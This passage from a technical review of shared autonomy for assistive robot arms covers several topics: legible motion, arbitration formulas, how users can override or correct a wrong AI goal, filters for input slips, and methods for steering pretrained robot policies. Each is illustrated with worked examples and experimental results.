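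The idea of bringing legibility into shared autonomy predates the work of Liu and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first to do so. Dragan and Srinivasa listed legible behaviour among the challenges for shared control in their 2013 paper on blending. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, had also built an assistive robot that exaggerates its movements, choosing them with a ratio of probabilities very similar to the one Liu and colleagues use. They wanted the robot to teach people how to steer so that the AI could infer their goal. For example, if someone wants a notepad that lies next to a marker, pushing the joystick past the notepad, away from the marker, reveals the goal sooner than pushing straight at the notepad. The robot demonstrated this by moving that way.

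Nine people used this robot, nine others had written instructions, and another nine had neither. Those who saw the exaggerated movements were the most likely to reach their goal with less steering than average. Eight of them adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth was often confused and pushed the opposite way to cancel the robot's guidance. In a new layout without assistance, all three groups steered only slightly more clearly than before, raising the AI's confidence in the right goal by 2% to 4%.

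A bend in the robot's path can show what the AI has inferred or suggest how the user could steer, and a user who recognises neither purpose may take it for interference. Written instructions might prevent this, and Jonnavittula and Losey propose combining them with the movements.

### Scoring one movement at a time

Earlier methods optimised the whole path in advance, but a user's next push can make such a plan useless. Liu and colleagues' software therefore chooses only the next small movement. It takes the object with the highest estimated probability as the inferred goal, then scores possible full-speed movements in a cone of directions around the direct line to that object.

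To calculate the score, the software takes the model of the user with which it interprets joystick inputs and applies it to the robot's own possible movements:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most confusable alternative)

The most confusable alternative is whichever other object fits the movement best. A legibility of zero means that the movement would suit a user with either goal equally well. A negative value means that it suggests the wrong object. The robot then chooses the movement with the highest total:

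total = λ × legibility + progress

Progress is the negative of the distance that would remain to the inferred goal after the movement, so a shorter distance gives a higher score. λ sets how much legibility counts. At λ = 0 the robot takes the direct path, as in ordinary shared control.

In an invented example, the AI has inferred that the user wants the cup, and the bottle is the only other possible target. The table compares a movement straight to the cup with one that bends away from the bottle.

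| | Direct movement | Bent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the user wants the cup | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Probability if the user wants the bottle | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Legibility (natural logarithm) | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Progress | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| Total at λ = 0 | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| Total at λ = 1 | −0.97 | −0.13 |

The direct movement scores better at λ = 0, and the bent one scores much better at λ = 1. The bent movement starts to score better at a λ of about 0.06, because it makes only slightly less progress than the direct one. It is less predictable (0.25 against 0.30), but it is much stronger evidence that the goal is the cup.

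With only two objects and small steps, Liu and colleagues' formulas reduce to a simple rule for the direction of movement:

direction = u + λβ(u − v)

Here u and v are arrows of length 1 that point from the hand to the inferred goal and to the other object, and β is the model's setting for how reliably people choose good movements. The second part pushes the hand away from the other object, so the robot aims past the cup on the side away from the bottle. If the two objects lie in nearly the same direction from the hand, u and v are nearly equal and the robot needs a large λ to bend its path visibly. The same λ can therefore produce a slight bend in one scene and a large one in another.

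### What the experiments found

In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to move a dot across a screen to one of two targets. From the starting point, the targets were only about two degrees apart. Each person made five attempts at each of three settings of λ. Halfway through, the software paused for them to say whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

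| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With two possible answers, 54% is close to chance, as expected when the direct paths to the two targets were almost identical. The experiment shows convincingly that a bend in the path can convey a choice between two objects when the direct path conveys almost nothing. In an easier layout, the improvement would be smaller, as in the tea task.

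Both legible settings also significantly reduced effort, measured as how far people pushed the stick on average. Increasing λ from 5 to 10 made no significant difference to effort or the answers. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the milder one, even though its movement was slightly harder to read. A strong bend takes the arm further from the direction the user is pushing, so it might also weaken the user's sense of agency, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

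People could answer only with one of the two targets, so the experiment could not show whether anyone thought the robot was heading for neither, as some of Dragan and Srinivasa's observers did. The ratings in the last two rows also come from a single attempt per setting. The paper describes these attempts only as "sequential". If everyone made them in the same order, practice may have raised the later scores.

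The second experiment used a real arm with six joints and two small boxes 8 cm apart. Fifteen people made five attempts with λ at 0 and five with λ at 1, in random order. With legible motion, average effort fell by 27%, but the time per attempt rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Ratings rose from 5.1 to 8.3 for intuitiveness and from 5.3 to 8.2 for collaboration.

Because effort is averaged over time, a longer attempt partly offsets the reduction in effort. If the researchers calculated it as they did in the simulation, multiplying the averages by the durations gives a reduction in total input of about 18%. That would still be worthwhile for many people who tire easily, even though each reach would take just over a second longer.

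The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask people which box it had inferred, since this would have interrupted the interaction and raised safety concerns. So the evidence that people read the arm correctly is indirect. They pushed less, which could mean they recognised a correct guess and let the robot finish, or that they gave way to an arm that was moving decisively. Asking them to name the inferred box after each attempt would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

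Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between ratings of intuitiveness and collaboration, and conclude that feeling understood is the main reason people collaborate well with the robot. But each participant gave both ratings after the same attempt, so someone who simply liked the robot would have scored it highly on both.

### When there are more than two objects

A kitchen table usually holds more than two objects, so bending away from one can mean bending towards another. Dragan and Srinivasa found that with three goals in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because exaggerating the movement to either side suggests the goal on that side. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a bend to the left makes the right-hand object less likely but makes the left-hand one the alternative most easily confused with the target.

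When one object is directly behind another, the arrows u and v point the same way, so no initial change of direction can indicate one object rather than the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested such layouts or cluttered scenes.

Hoegerman and colleagues doubt that movement alone is clear enough in everyday settings and argue that robots often need an explicit signal, such as a display. A box around the middle cup would work in all these layouts without slowing the arm. Liu and colleagues did not compare legible motion with a display, so their results do not show which is better for two objects or whether a system should use both.

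### The destination or the way there?

Even with one object on the table, the user may want to know which way the arm will go around an obstacle. Goyal and colleagues found that what a robot signals matters a great deal when people walk past it. In their first study, 45 people repeatedly met a wheeled robot in a hallway two metres wide. The robot's movement signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for in one version, which side it would pass on in three others, and nothing in a fifth.

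When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, it and the pedestrian were on course for a comfortable pass 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest approach. When it signalled its destination, they were on course only 0.1 seconds before their closest approach, no better than the 0.3 seconds with no signal. The pedestrians could already see which end the robot was heading for.

Two of the three side-signalling versions also adapted to the side the pedestrian seemed to prefer, so some of their benefit may have come from the robot moving out of the pedestrian's way. The third chose its side at random and still did much better than no signal on this measure, but people did not rate it as more competent. Participants also did not say they could tell the robot's direction more quickly with any version.

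In the second study, another 45 people answered questions about an audio recording while they walked. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but they and the robot still resolved the encounter earlier when the robot signalled which side it would take. People may respond to legible movement without noticing it. This would be useful for someone who eats or talks while a robotic arm works, although avoiding a robot in a hallway is a different task from steering one.

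### A clear path to the wrong object

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI is confident but wrong. They warn that legible assistance could make such an error easier to see and harder to ignore.

In the earlier example, the user wants the bottle, but the AI has inferred the cup. Following the direct path to the cup for 10 cm adds 0.8 cm to the route to the bottle, while following the bent path for 10 cm adds 3.2 cm. The bend indicates the cup because it would be a detour on the way to the bottle, so a user who wants the bottle is taken on that detour.

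The bent path is still worthwhile if the user notices the mistake and stops the arm early enough. Stopping after 9 cm on the bent path sets the user back about as much as stopping after 20 cm on the direct one. At 5 cm per second, the user has to react within 1.8 seconds instead of 4. A student with a game controller could probably do this easily, but someone who has to operate a switch with their breath might see the mistake sooner and still be unable to stop the arm in time.

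The AI's share of control also matters. In Liu and colleagues' system, that share rises with the AI's confidence and as the arm nears the inferred goal, so confident mistakes are the hardest to override. In Dragan and Srinivasa's early experiment, the students who preferred timid assistance when the AI had the wrong target might have tolerated assertive assistance better if they could have seen the error immediately. Or they might have found it more frustrating to watch the arm move clearly in the wrong direction. Researchers could test this by making the AI wrong in some attempts and measuring how long people take to notice, how far the arm has moved by then, and how much they have to steer to bring it back.

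## How can a user step in when the AI is wrong?

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a bottle, but its user wants the cup. The user could stop the arm, which prevents an accident but doesn't get them the cup. They could switch the AI off and steer by hand. They could override the movement, so that the arm follows their push even though the AI still has the bottle as its goal. Or they could give the AI evidence that changes its guess about what they want, so that it helps them reach the cup.

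A system can offer one of these options without the others, and many systems use the same joystick for several of them. In blending, a push towards the cup moves the arm, and the AI also treats it as evidence of the user's goal. Letting go of the joystick stops the arm in some systems and gives the AI control in others.

### A deadlock over the next mapping

An AI that only suggests input mappings can't move the arm to the wrong object on its own, but it can leave the user stuck. Pascher and colleagues describe a deadlock in which no suggested mapping leads to the object the user wants, and the suggestions won't improve until the gripper's camera gets a new view.

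The simplest remedy is to let the user disable the AI and go back to switching modes by hand. This works no matter how badly the AI performs, but Pascher and colleagues warn that having this option may make the AI seem less useful.

They propose an extra mode that turns the gripper on the spot, so that the camera sees the scene from a new angle and the network may suggest a better mapping. They also propose letting the user's steering change the AI's confidence. Moving towards the object the AI has chosen would raise that confidence, and moving away would lower it and trigger a new suggestion.

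The group reports no test of these ideas. To use the camera mode, people have to know that the suggestions depend on the camera and work out which way to turn it. They also have to control the mode from a device that may have only one axis and one button, and it won't help if the network can't recognise the object from any angle. Moving away from the wrong object is easier to discover, because many people would do it anyway. A few manual movements also change what the camera sees, so a user might only need to switch the AI off briefly.

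### When pushing back is not enough

In blending, the arm can keep moving towards the wrong object while the user resists. Suppose the AI steers towards the bottle at full strength (1) and the user pushes the joystick all the way in the opposite direction (−1). With α as the robot's share of control, the speed towards the bottle is:

α × 1 + (1 − α) × (−1) = 2α − 1

Even with the cap of 0.8 that Belsare and colleagues place on α, the weight given to the AI's command, a user who pushes the opposite way may only be able to slow the arm down. At 0.8, the arm continues towards the bottle at 60% of full speed, and it backs away only if α is below 0.5. Once the joystick is at its limit, pushing harder makes no difference.

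Liu and colleagues, who made the arm's path reveal the inferred goal, let α vary between 0.4 and 0.8. Written in terms of the robot's share, their rule is:

α = 0.4 + 0.4 × confidence × closeness

Confidence rises from 0 to 1 as the AI's belief in its goal rises from 60% to 100%. Closeness rises from 0 to 1 as the hand approaches that goal. The table shows how close the hand must be to the goal before a full push in the opposite direction can no longer reverse the arm. The distances are based on the real robot's workspace, which measures about 78 cm from corner to corner.

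| AI's belief in its goal | Distance within which the user cannot reverse the arm |
|---|---|
| 60% | None |
| 70% | 8 cm |
| 80% | 35 cm |
| 90% | 44 cm |
| 100% | 49 cm |

Once α is above 0.5 and the AI steers straight for its goal, the arm gets closer to that goal whichever way the user pushes, and α rises further as the arm approaches. The user can regain control only by changing the AI's belief.

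Pulling back may not lower the AI's belief in the wrong goal. The AI compares how well a push fits each possible goal, and a push away from two neighbouring objects fits both equally badly. Suppose a cup and a bottle are both 30 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 5 cm to the right and the bottle 5 cm to the left, and the AI's belief that the user wants the bottle is 90%. If the user pulls straight back with full force, the belief stays at 90%, α is 0.58, and the arm keeps moving forward at just under 1 cm per second.

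A push to the right gives the AI some evidence that the user wants the cup. Each centimetre shortens the distance to the cup by 0.15 cm and lengthens the distance to the bottle by 0.18 cm. If the model's sensitivity is 1 per centimetre, this multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by 1.4. If we ignore the arm's own movement, the user would have to make seven such one-centimetre pushes before the AI assigned the cup a higher probability than the bottle.

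A user of this system should push towards the object they want, not just away from the wrong one. People may not work this out on their own in the few seconds available. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the system was confident in a wrong guess, so we don't know how many of their participants would have managed it.

### Movements that tell the AI more

Software can help the user give useful evidence of what they want. When two objects stand side by side, moving the robot's hand sideways helps show which one the user wants, but moving it up or down does not. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) describes a system that selects the control mode in which the user's next movement will be most informative. The system simulates a short movement along each of the robot's degrees of freedom, predicts how the probability of each goal would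 change, and looks for the mode that would separate those probabilities most. The user presses a button to request this and can still change modes manually.

Eight people tested it on a real robot arm, using both a two-axis joystick and a head array. They reached for one of five objects, and in a harder task they poured from a cup and then set it down. The AI inferred the goal and blended its commands with theirs throughout.

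People using the head array pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could request a mode. People using the joystick made fewer manual mode switches, but their requests offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 attempts with the option to request a mode and 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A single press of this kind could help someone who has only a few switches and has to correct a wrong guess. But Gopinath and Argall did not introduce wrong guesses or report how often they occurred. Participants made most of their requests early in an attempt, when the AI was still uncertain. Some left the selected mode immediately without moving in it, so the AI learned nothing. These participants may not have understood why the software had put them in a mode that did not take them closer to the object.

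### What happens when the user lets go?

The user who is pulling back from the bottle might give up and release the joystick. In Liu and colleagues' system, letting go gives the AI full control, and the arm speeds up from under 1 cm per second to 5 cm per second. They chose this rule so that users could leave the rest to the AI once they saw it had understood them. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the arm moved only while the participant used the joystick, so letting go stopped it even when α was 1.

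If the AI may be wrong, it is safer for the arm to stop when the user releases the joystick, because the user doesn't have to decide or aim anything. But this also forces people to keep steering when the AI is right, which is tiring, and someone who uses a mouth-held joystick can't hold it while eating from a fork. With a sip-and-puff switch, "letting go" means breathing normally, so an arm that stopped every time would hardly move. If the arm carries on instead, dropping the joystick counts as consent, and the user needs a separate way to stop the arm that they can reach at any moment.

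In Gopinath and Argall's compromise, the probabilities of the goals drift back towards equality when the user gives no input, because old pushes become weaker evidence of what the person wants now. The AI's share of control depends on its confidence in a goal, so its help fades too. A user who has been pushing against the arm can pause and start again without the old mistake counting against them. In 500 simulated runs, the method and ordinary Bayesian updating both identified the goal correctly 87% of the time while the simulated user was steering, so the forgetting did little harm to accuracy. It would be more of a nuisance for someone who has to rest after every push, because a correct guess would fade as well.

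How fast the belief fades matters more because their AI can take charge at low confidence. With five objects, its belief in each starts at 20%. The AI contributes nothing until its belief in one object exceeds 24%, but α reaches 0.7 at 28%. It could therefore overpower the user based on a guess that is probably wrong by its own estimate.

### When may an AI treat an input as a mistake?

Not everything that looks like an intervention is one. Sip-and-puff users give four signals (hard and soft sips, hard and soft puffs), and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one into another. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, tried to detect such slips. They first recorded how well each person remembered what the signals did and how often a signal came out differently from what the person intended. Their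 software combines these records with a model of what the person is likely to want next:

P(action | signal) ∝ P(action) × P(signal | action)

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff changes the mode. The software estimates a 90% chance that the user will continue forward and a 10% chance that they will change modes. It then registers a hard puff. This user produces a hard puff by accident in 20% of attempts at a soft one, and succeeds in 90% of attempts at a hard one. The probability of a slip is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and that of a deliberate mode change to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the software would put the chance of a slip at 0.18 / 0.27, or about 67%.

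If the software is certain enough, it either blocks the user's signal or replaces it with the one it infers the user meant. Ten people tried both versions, and a version without help, by steering a simulated robot along set paths with a sip-and-puff switch. They made 120 attempts with each version. Replacing signals led to the shortest times, the most successful attempts and a lower workload. Blocking them was slower than giving no help. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that people whose signals had no effect had to stop and work out the right one. Without help, they could still reach the right mode after a wrong signal, because switching twice in one direction was equivalent to switching once in the other.

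The software had the path in advance, so it could work out which signal should come next. Participants had no reason to leave the path, and the experiment did not test wrong guesses about what they wanted. In daily life, a user who puffs hard to change modes and move away from the wrong object would produce the same signal as one who puffs hard by mistake. The 67% in the example is based on the expectation that the user wants to go forward, which is wrong whenever the AI has the wrong goal.

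Filters for joystick commands have a similar problem. *Advanced Shared Autonomy from Controlled Environments to the Real-World for Object Telemanipulation*, Bowman's doctoral thesis, describes a common type that passes on the operator's command only if its direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the robot's own command. Suppose the robot has knocked the cup over. The operator tries to back off for another attempt, but the robot's plan assumes that nothing has changed, so the filter blocks the retreat. It also lets through a push that is much too strong, as long as it points in the right direction.

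The thesis proposes comparing the present disagreement with the one a moment earlier:

e = (user's command now − robot's command now) / (robot's command before − user's command before)

If the size of e is below 1, the user's and robot's commands are converging, and the filter accepts the user's command. Otherwise it calculates a compromise between them. Suppose the robot's command stays at 1 and the user slows a retreat from −0.4 to −0.2. The disagreement shrinks from 1.4 to 1.2, so the filter accepts the user's command. If the user instead switches abruptly from 0.5 to −0.2, the disagreement grows from 0.5 to 1.2, and the arm follows the compromise.

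Bowman reports better task performance and a higher proportion of accepted commands than with existing filters. But when an operator retreats at a steady −0.2, e has a magnitude of exactly 1, so the filter does not simply accept even calm, persistent opposition. The method also assumes a known goal, so it allows for disagreement about how to grasp the cup but not about whether to grasp the cup or the bottle.

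All these filters evaluate the user's input against the AI's estimate of the task, so they are least reliable when the user most needs to intervene. Taking repetition into account could be one safeguard. If the user in the example gives a second hard puff, the products become 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for two slips and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for a deliberate signal, and the probability of a slip falls from 67% to 31%. The software by Gopinath and colleagues processes each signal separately, so it would block or replace the second one too.

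Commands to stop the arm or switch off the AI should bypass such a filter, because ignoring a real stop command could injure someone, whereas obeying an accidental one only wastes a few seconds.

### Correcting a pretrained robot policy

The systems described so far choose from a list of objects. Newer ones use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Such a model is a policy, a rule that determines the robot's next action. It may have no list of goals whose probabilities a user could shift, so researchers have looked for other ways to let people correct it.

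Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, leave the policy as it is and blend its output with the user's commands. They compared three rules, all of which give the policy full control when the user lets go. With takeover, α drops to 0 as soon as the user touches the joystick. With equal blending, it drops to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

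The table shows the direction the arm moves under each rule when both commands are equally strong, measured from the direction of the policy's command.

| Direction of user's push | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 60° | 30° | 2° |
| 90° | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 120° | 120° | 60° | 117° |
| 180° (opposite) | 180° | No movement | 180° |

The agreement rule solves the problem of the arm that won't turn back, because a user who pushes directly against the policy gets almost complete control. But a user who wants to go 60 degrees to one side of the policy's direction gets almost none, because the software counts this as agreement. They would have to push more than 90 degrees away to get control, which is hard to guess and even harder with a switch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreement needs a better rule.

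Unlike most studies of blending, this one made the AI fail often. The policy on its own succeeded in 8.3% of attempts. Fourteen people without disabilities, aged 18 to 37, used a gamepad for two simulated tasks. Thirteen of them also did two tasks with a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. Participants tried each task three times with each method. Workload is scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
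|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

With the real arm, all three rules led to significantly more successes than manual steering, and participants had to steer for less than half the time. A policy that nearly always fails by itself can evidently still help someone who can correct it.

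In the simulation, equal blending improved neither success nor workload. The researchers suggest this was because one task required people to keep moving against the policy, and an α of 0.5 leaves the arm standing still when the two oppose each other. Takeover avoids this standstill and is the easiest rule to explain. The researchers tested each rule against manual steering and against the policy on its own, but they report no direct comparisons among the three rules, so it is unclear from the results which is best.

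After the user opens or closes the gripper, the policy cannot reverse this for five seconds on the real arm, which gives the correction time to have an effect. But if the user moves the hand off course and then lets go, the policy immediately resumes with the same instruction. The correction then helps only if the policy does better from the arm's new position, much as turning the gripper's camera might lead to a better mapping. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail when the policy is confidently wrong. If it has misunderstood which object the user wants, the user may have to do the whole task manually.

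A man of 40 with quadriplegia also tried the system at home, using large joysticks and buttons that he operated with his shoulders. In simulation and with the real arm, he was faster with the system's help but ranked manual steering first. With the real arm, he also rated his workload higher under all three rules (37 to 44) than with manual steering (28). He was a very experienced robot operator, had no training with the new system, and did not know which rule was active. Taking over from an AI at the right moment also takes effort, and a skilled user like him may find it more tiring than steering.

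### Changing how the policy generates a movement

In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to blending. When several movements are possible, the policy may pick one that conflicts with the user's command, such as passing an obstacle on the right when the user pushes left. Their system instead uses the command while the policy is still working out its movement.

The policy they use starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of actions. At each step, Assistron adds a pull towards the user's command. For a single number, the pull is:

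(1 − t) / t × (user's command − policy's current estimate) / (r² + σ²)

Here t runs from 0 to 1 as the policy generates the sequence, r² is how uncertain the policy's estimate still is, and σ² is the assumed imprecision of the user. The pull is strong at the beginning and falls to zero by the end. A push to the left can therefore steer the policy onto the left-hand route and still leave the details to the policy.

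The method approximates Bayes' rule, with the policy's possible movements as the starting point and the push as evidence. This also shows when it will fail. If the possible movements form a single bell curve with variance s², Bayes' rule gives the same average result as ordinary blending with:

α = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Suppose σ² is 0.3. If the policy is uncertain and s² is 0.9, α is 0.25 and the user prevails. If the policy is confident and s² is 0.1, α is 0.75 and the arm continues against the user's push. Song and colleagues therefore warn that the system cannot reliably correct severe misunderstandings, such as heading for an irrelevant place. They suggest that future versions detect commands far from anything the policy would do and switch to manual control.

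Assistron also gives control to the user when a wrist camera shows that the robot's hand is near an object and the policy is about to open or close the gripper. It announces the handover on a screen and by vibrating the joystick. The user can step in at other times as well. The automatic handover suits a policy that can reach an object but often fails to grasp it. It also means that users don't have to watch for every possible error, although the detector classified only 81% of test images correctly.

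Seventeen beginners without disabilities used Assistron to tidy a table in five steps, such as putting a grape into a drawer and a pen into a cup. They gave spoken instructions and corrected the arm with a joystick. On average, they completed 91% of the steps, compared with 96% using the joystick alone and 14% when they could only give the policy spoken instructions. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), but people were active for only 57% of that time. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick, but also less trust.

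The researchers did not introduce errors on purpose, but some occurred. In one attempt, the policy lost sight of the cup and was about to drop the pen when the user guided the arm to the right place. In another, the arm stayed at the open drawer after the user asked for the grape, and the user had to pull it away. A short push could fix both mistakes because the policy had the right instruction. Participants could also correct a misunderstanding by speaking again, which changes the policy's goal, not just the arm's position. The experiment did not compare spoken corrections with the joystick.

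### Looking at the right object

Some people find it easier to look at the cup than to push the joystick towards it. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) use both signals in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. An eye tracker records which object the operator looks at, and the software combines this with the joystick input to update the probability that each object is the target. It then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0 (one object is certain) to 1 (all are equally likely). The robot's share of control is 1 minus the entropy.

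With six objects, a belief of 90% in one and 2% in each of the others gives an entropy of 0.27 and an AI share of 0.73. The joystick sets a position for the arm to move to, not a speed. With the settings from the experiment, the arm settles at a weighted average of that position and the likely targets, so moving the commanded position 10 cm away from the target would move the arm only 2.7 cm. But if the user keeps pushing, the commanded position moves further away and pulls the arm along. Continuing to push therefore has an effect it lacks in ordinary blending. Each glance at the right object also weakens the wrong belief.

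Twenty people (average age 22) used this system to pick three items from a container in a set order. They took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 seconds using a system that knew the target but helped only near it, and 24.7 seconds using one that drew the arm towards nearby objects. Their ratings of how much control they felt did not differ significantly between this system (5.7 out of 7) and the one that knew the target (5.8).

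Genua and colleagues report no test of wrong guesses, but the slowest system gives some incidental evidence. In the crowded container, it could pull the arm towards objects people did not want. Users rated their control at 3.1 and often described the movements as abrupt. The new system reached 90% confidence after 2.6 seconds on average, which would leave users less than two seconds of a typical attempt to notice and correct a mistake.

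In crowded scenes, it is worth preventing errors as well as correcting them. *Towards Shared Control in Clutter* (Welser, Quere and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving a type of shared control in which the software turns the gripper to suit an object as soon as the gripper enters a region around it. When regions overlap, the software may turn the gripper to suit an object in front while the user is reaching for a mug at the back. The method shrinks overlapping regions and uses an average orientation in the space between them, so the software commits to an object later. It raised success rates by 45% on average in simulations with up to ten tasks. In a pilot study, three users completed all five tasks in a scene.

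### Approving a guess in words

The user has less to undo if the AI asks before it acts. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch an operator steer a robot and describe in words what they are doing ("pick up the apple") and why ("put the apple on the plate"). If the operator approves the description, it becomes the instruction for a pretrained policy, which finishes the task. The operator can resume steering later, and the model then bases its next guess only on what has happened since, so a wrong guess does not carry over into the next one, unlike in systems that build up a belief over time.

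The researchers tried the system with a real arm on five tasks, five times each. People spent 35% and 40% less time steering than with versions that used the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna, respectively, to guess the operator's aim. In one task, sweeping up rubbish, neither general-purpose model produced a usable guess, so the operator did all the steering. When such a system declines to guess, the person loses its help but does not have to steer against the robot.

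Jia and colleagues did not deliberately insert wrong guesses or measure how often operators approved one by mistake. An operator could easily make that mistake when two sentences are similar, such as one that mentions a plate and one that mentions a basket. The model also lacks a reliable measure of its own confidence, so it cannot warn the operator when a sentence needs a closer look. Once the policy has started, an operator who has approved the wrong sentence must notice the error from the arm's movement and take over again.
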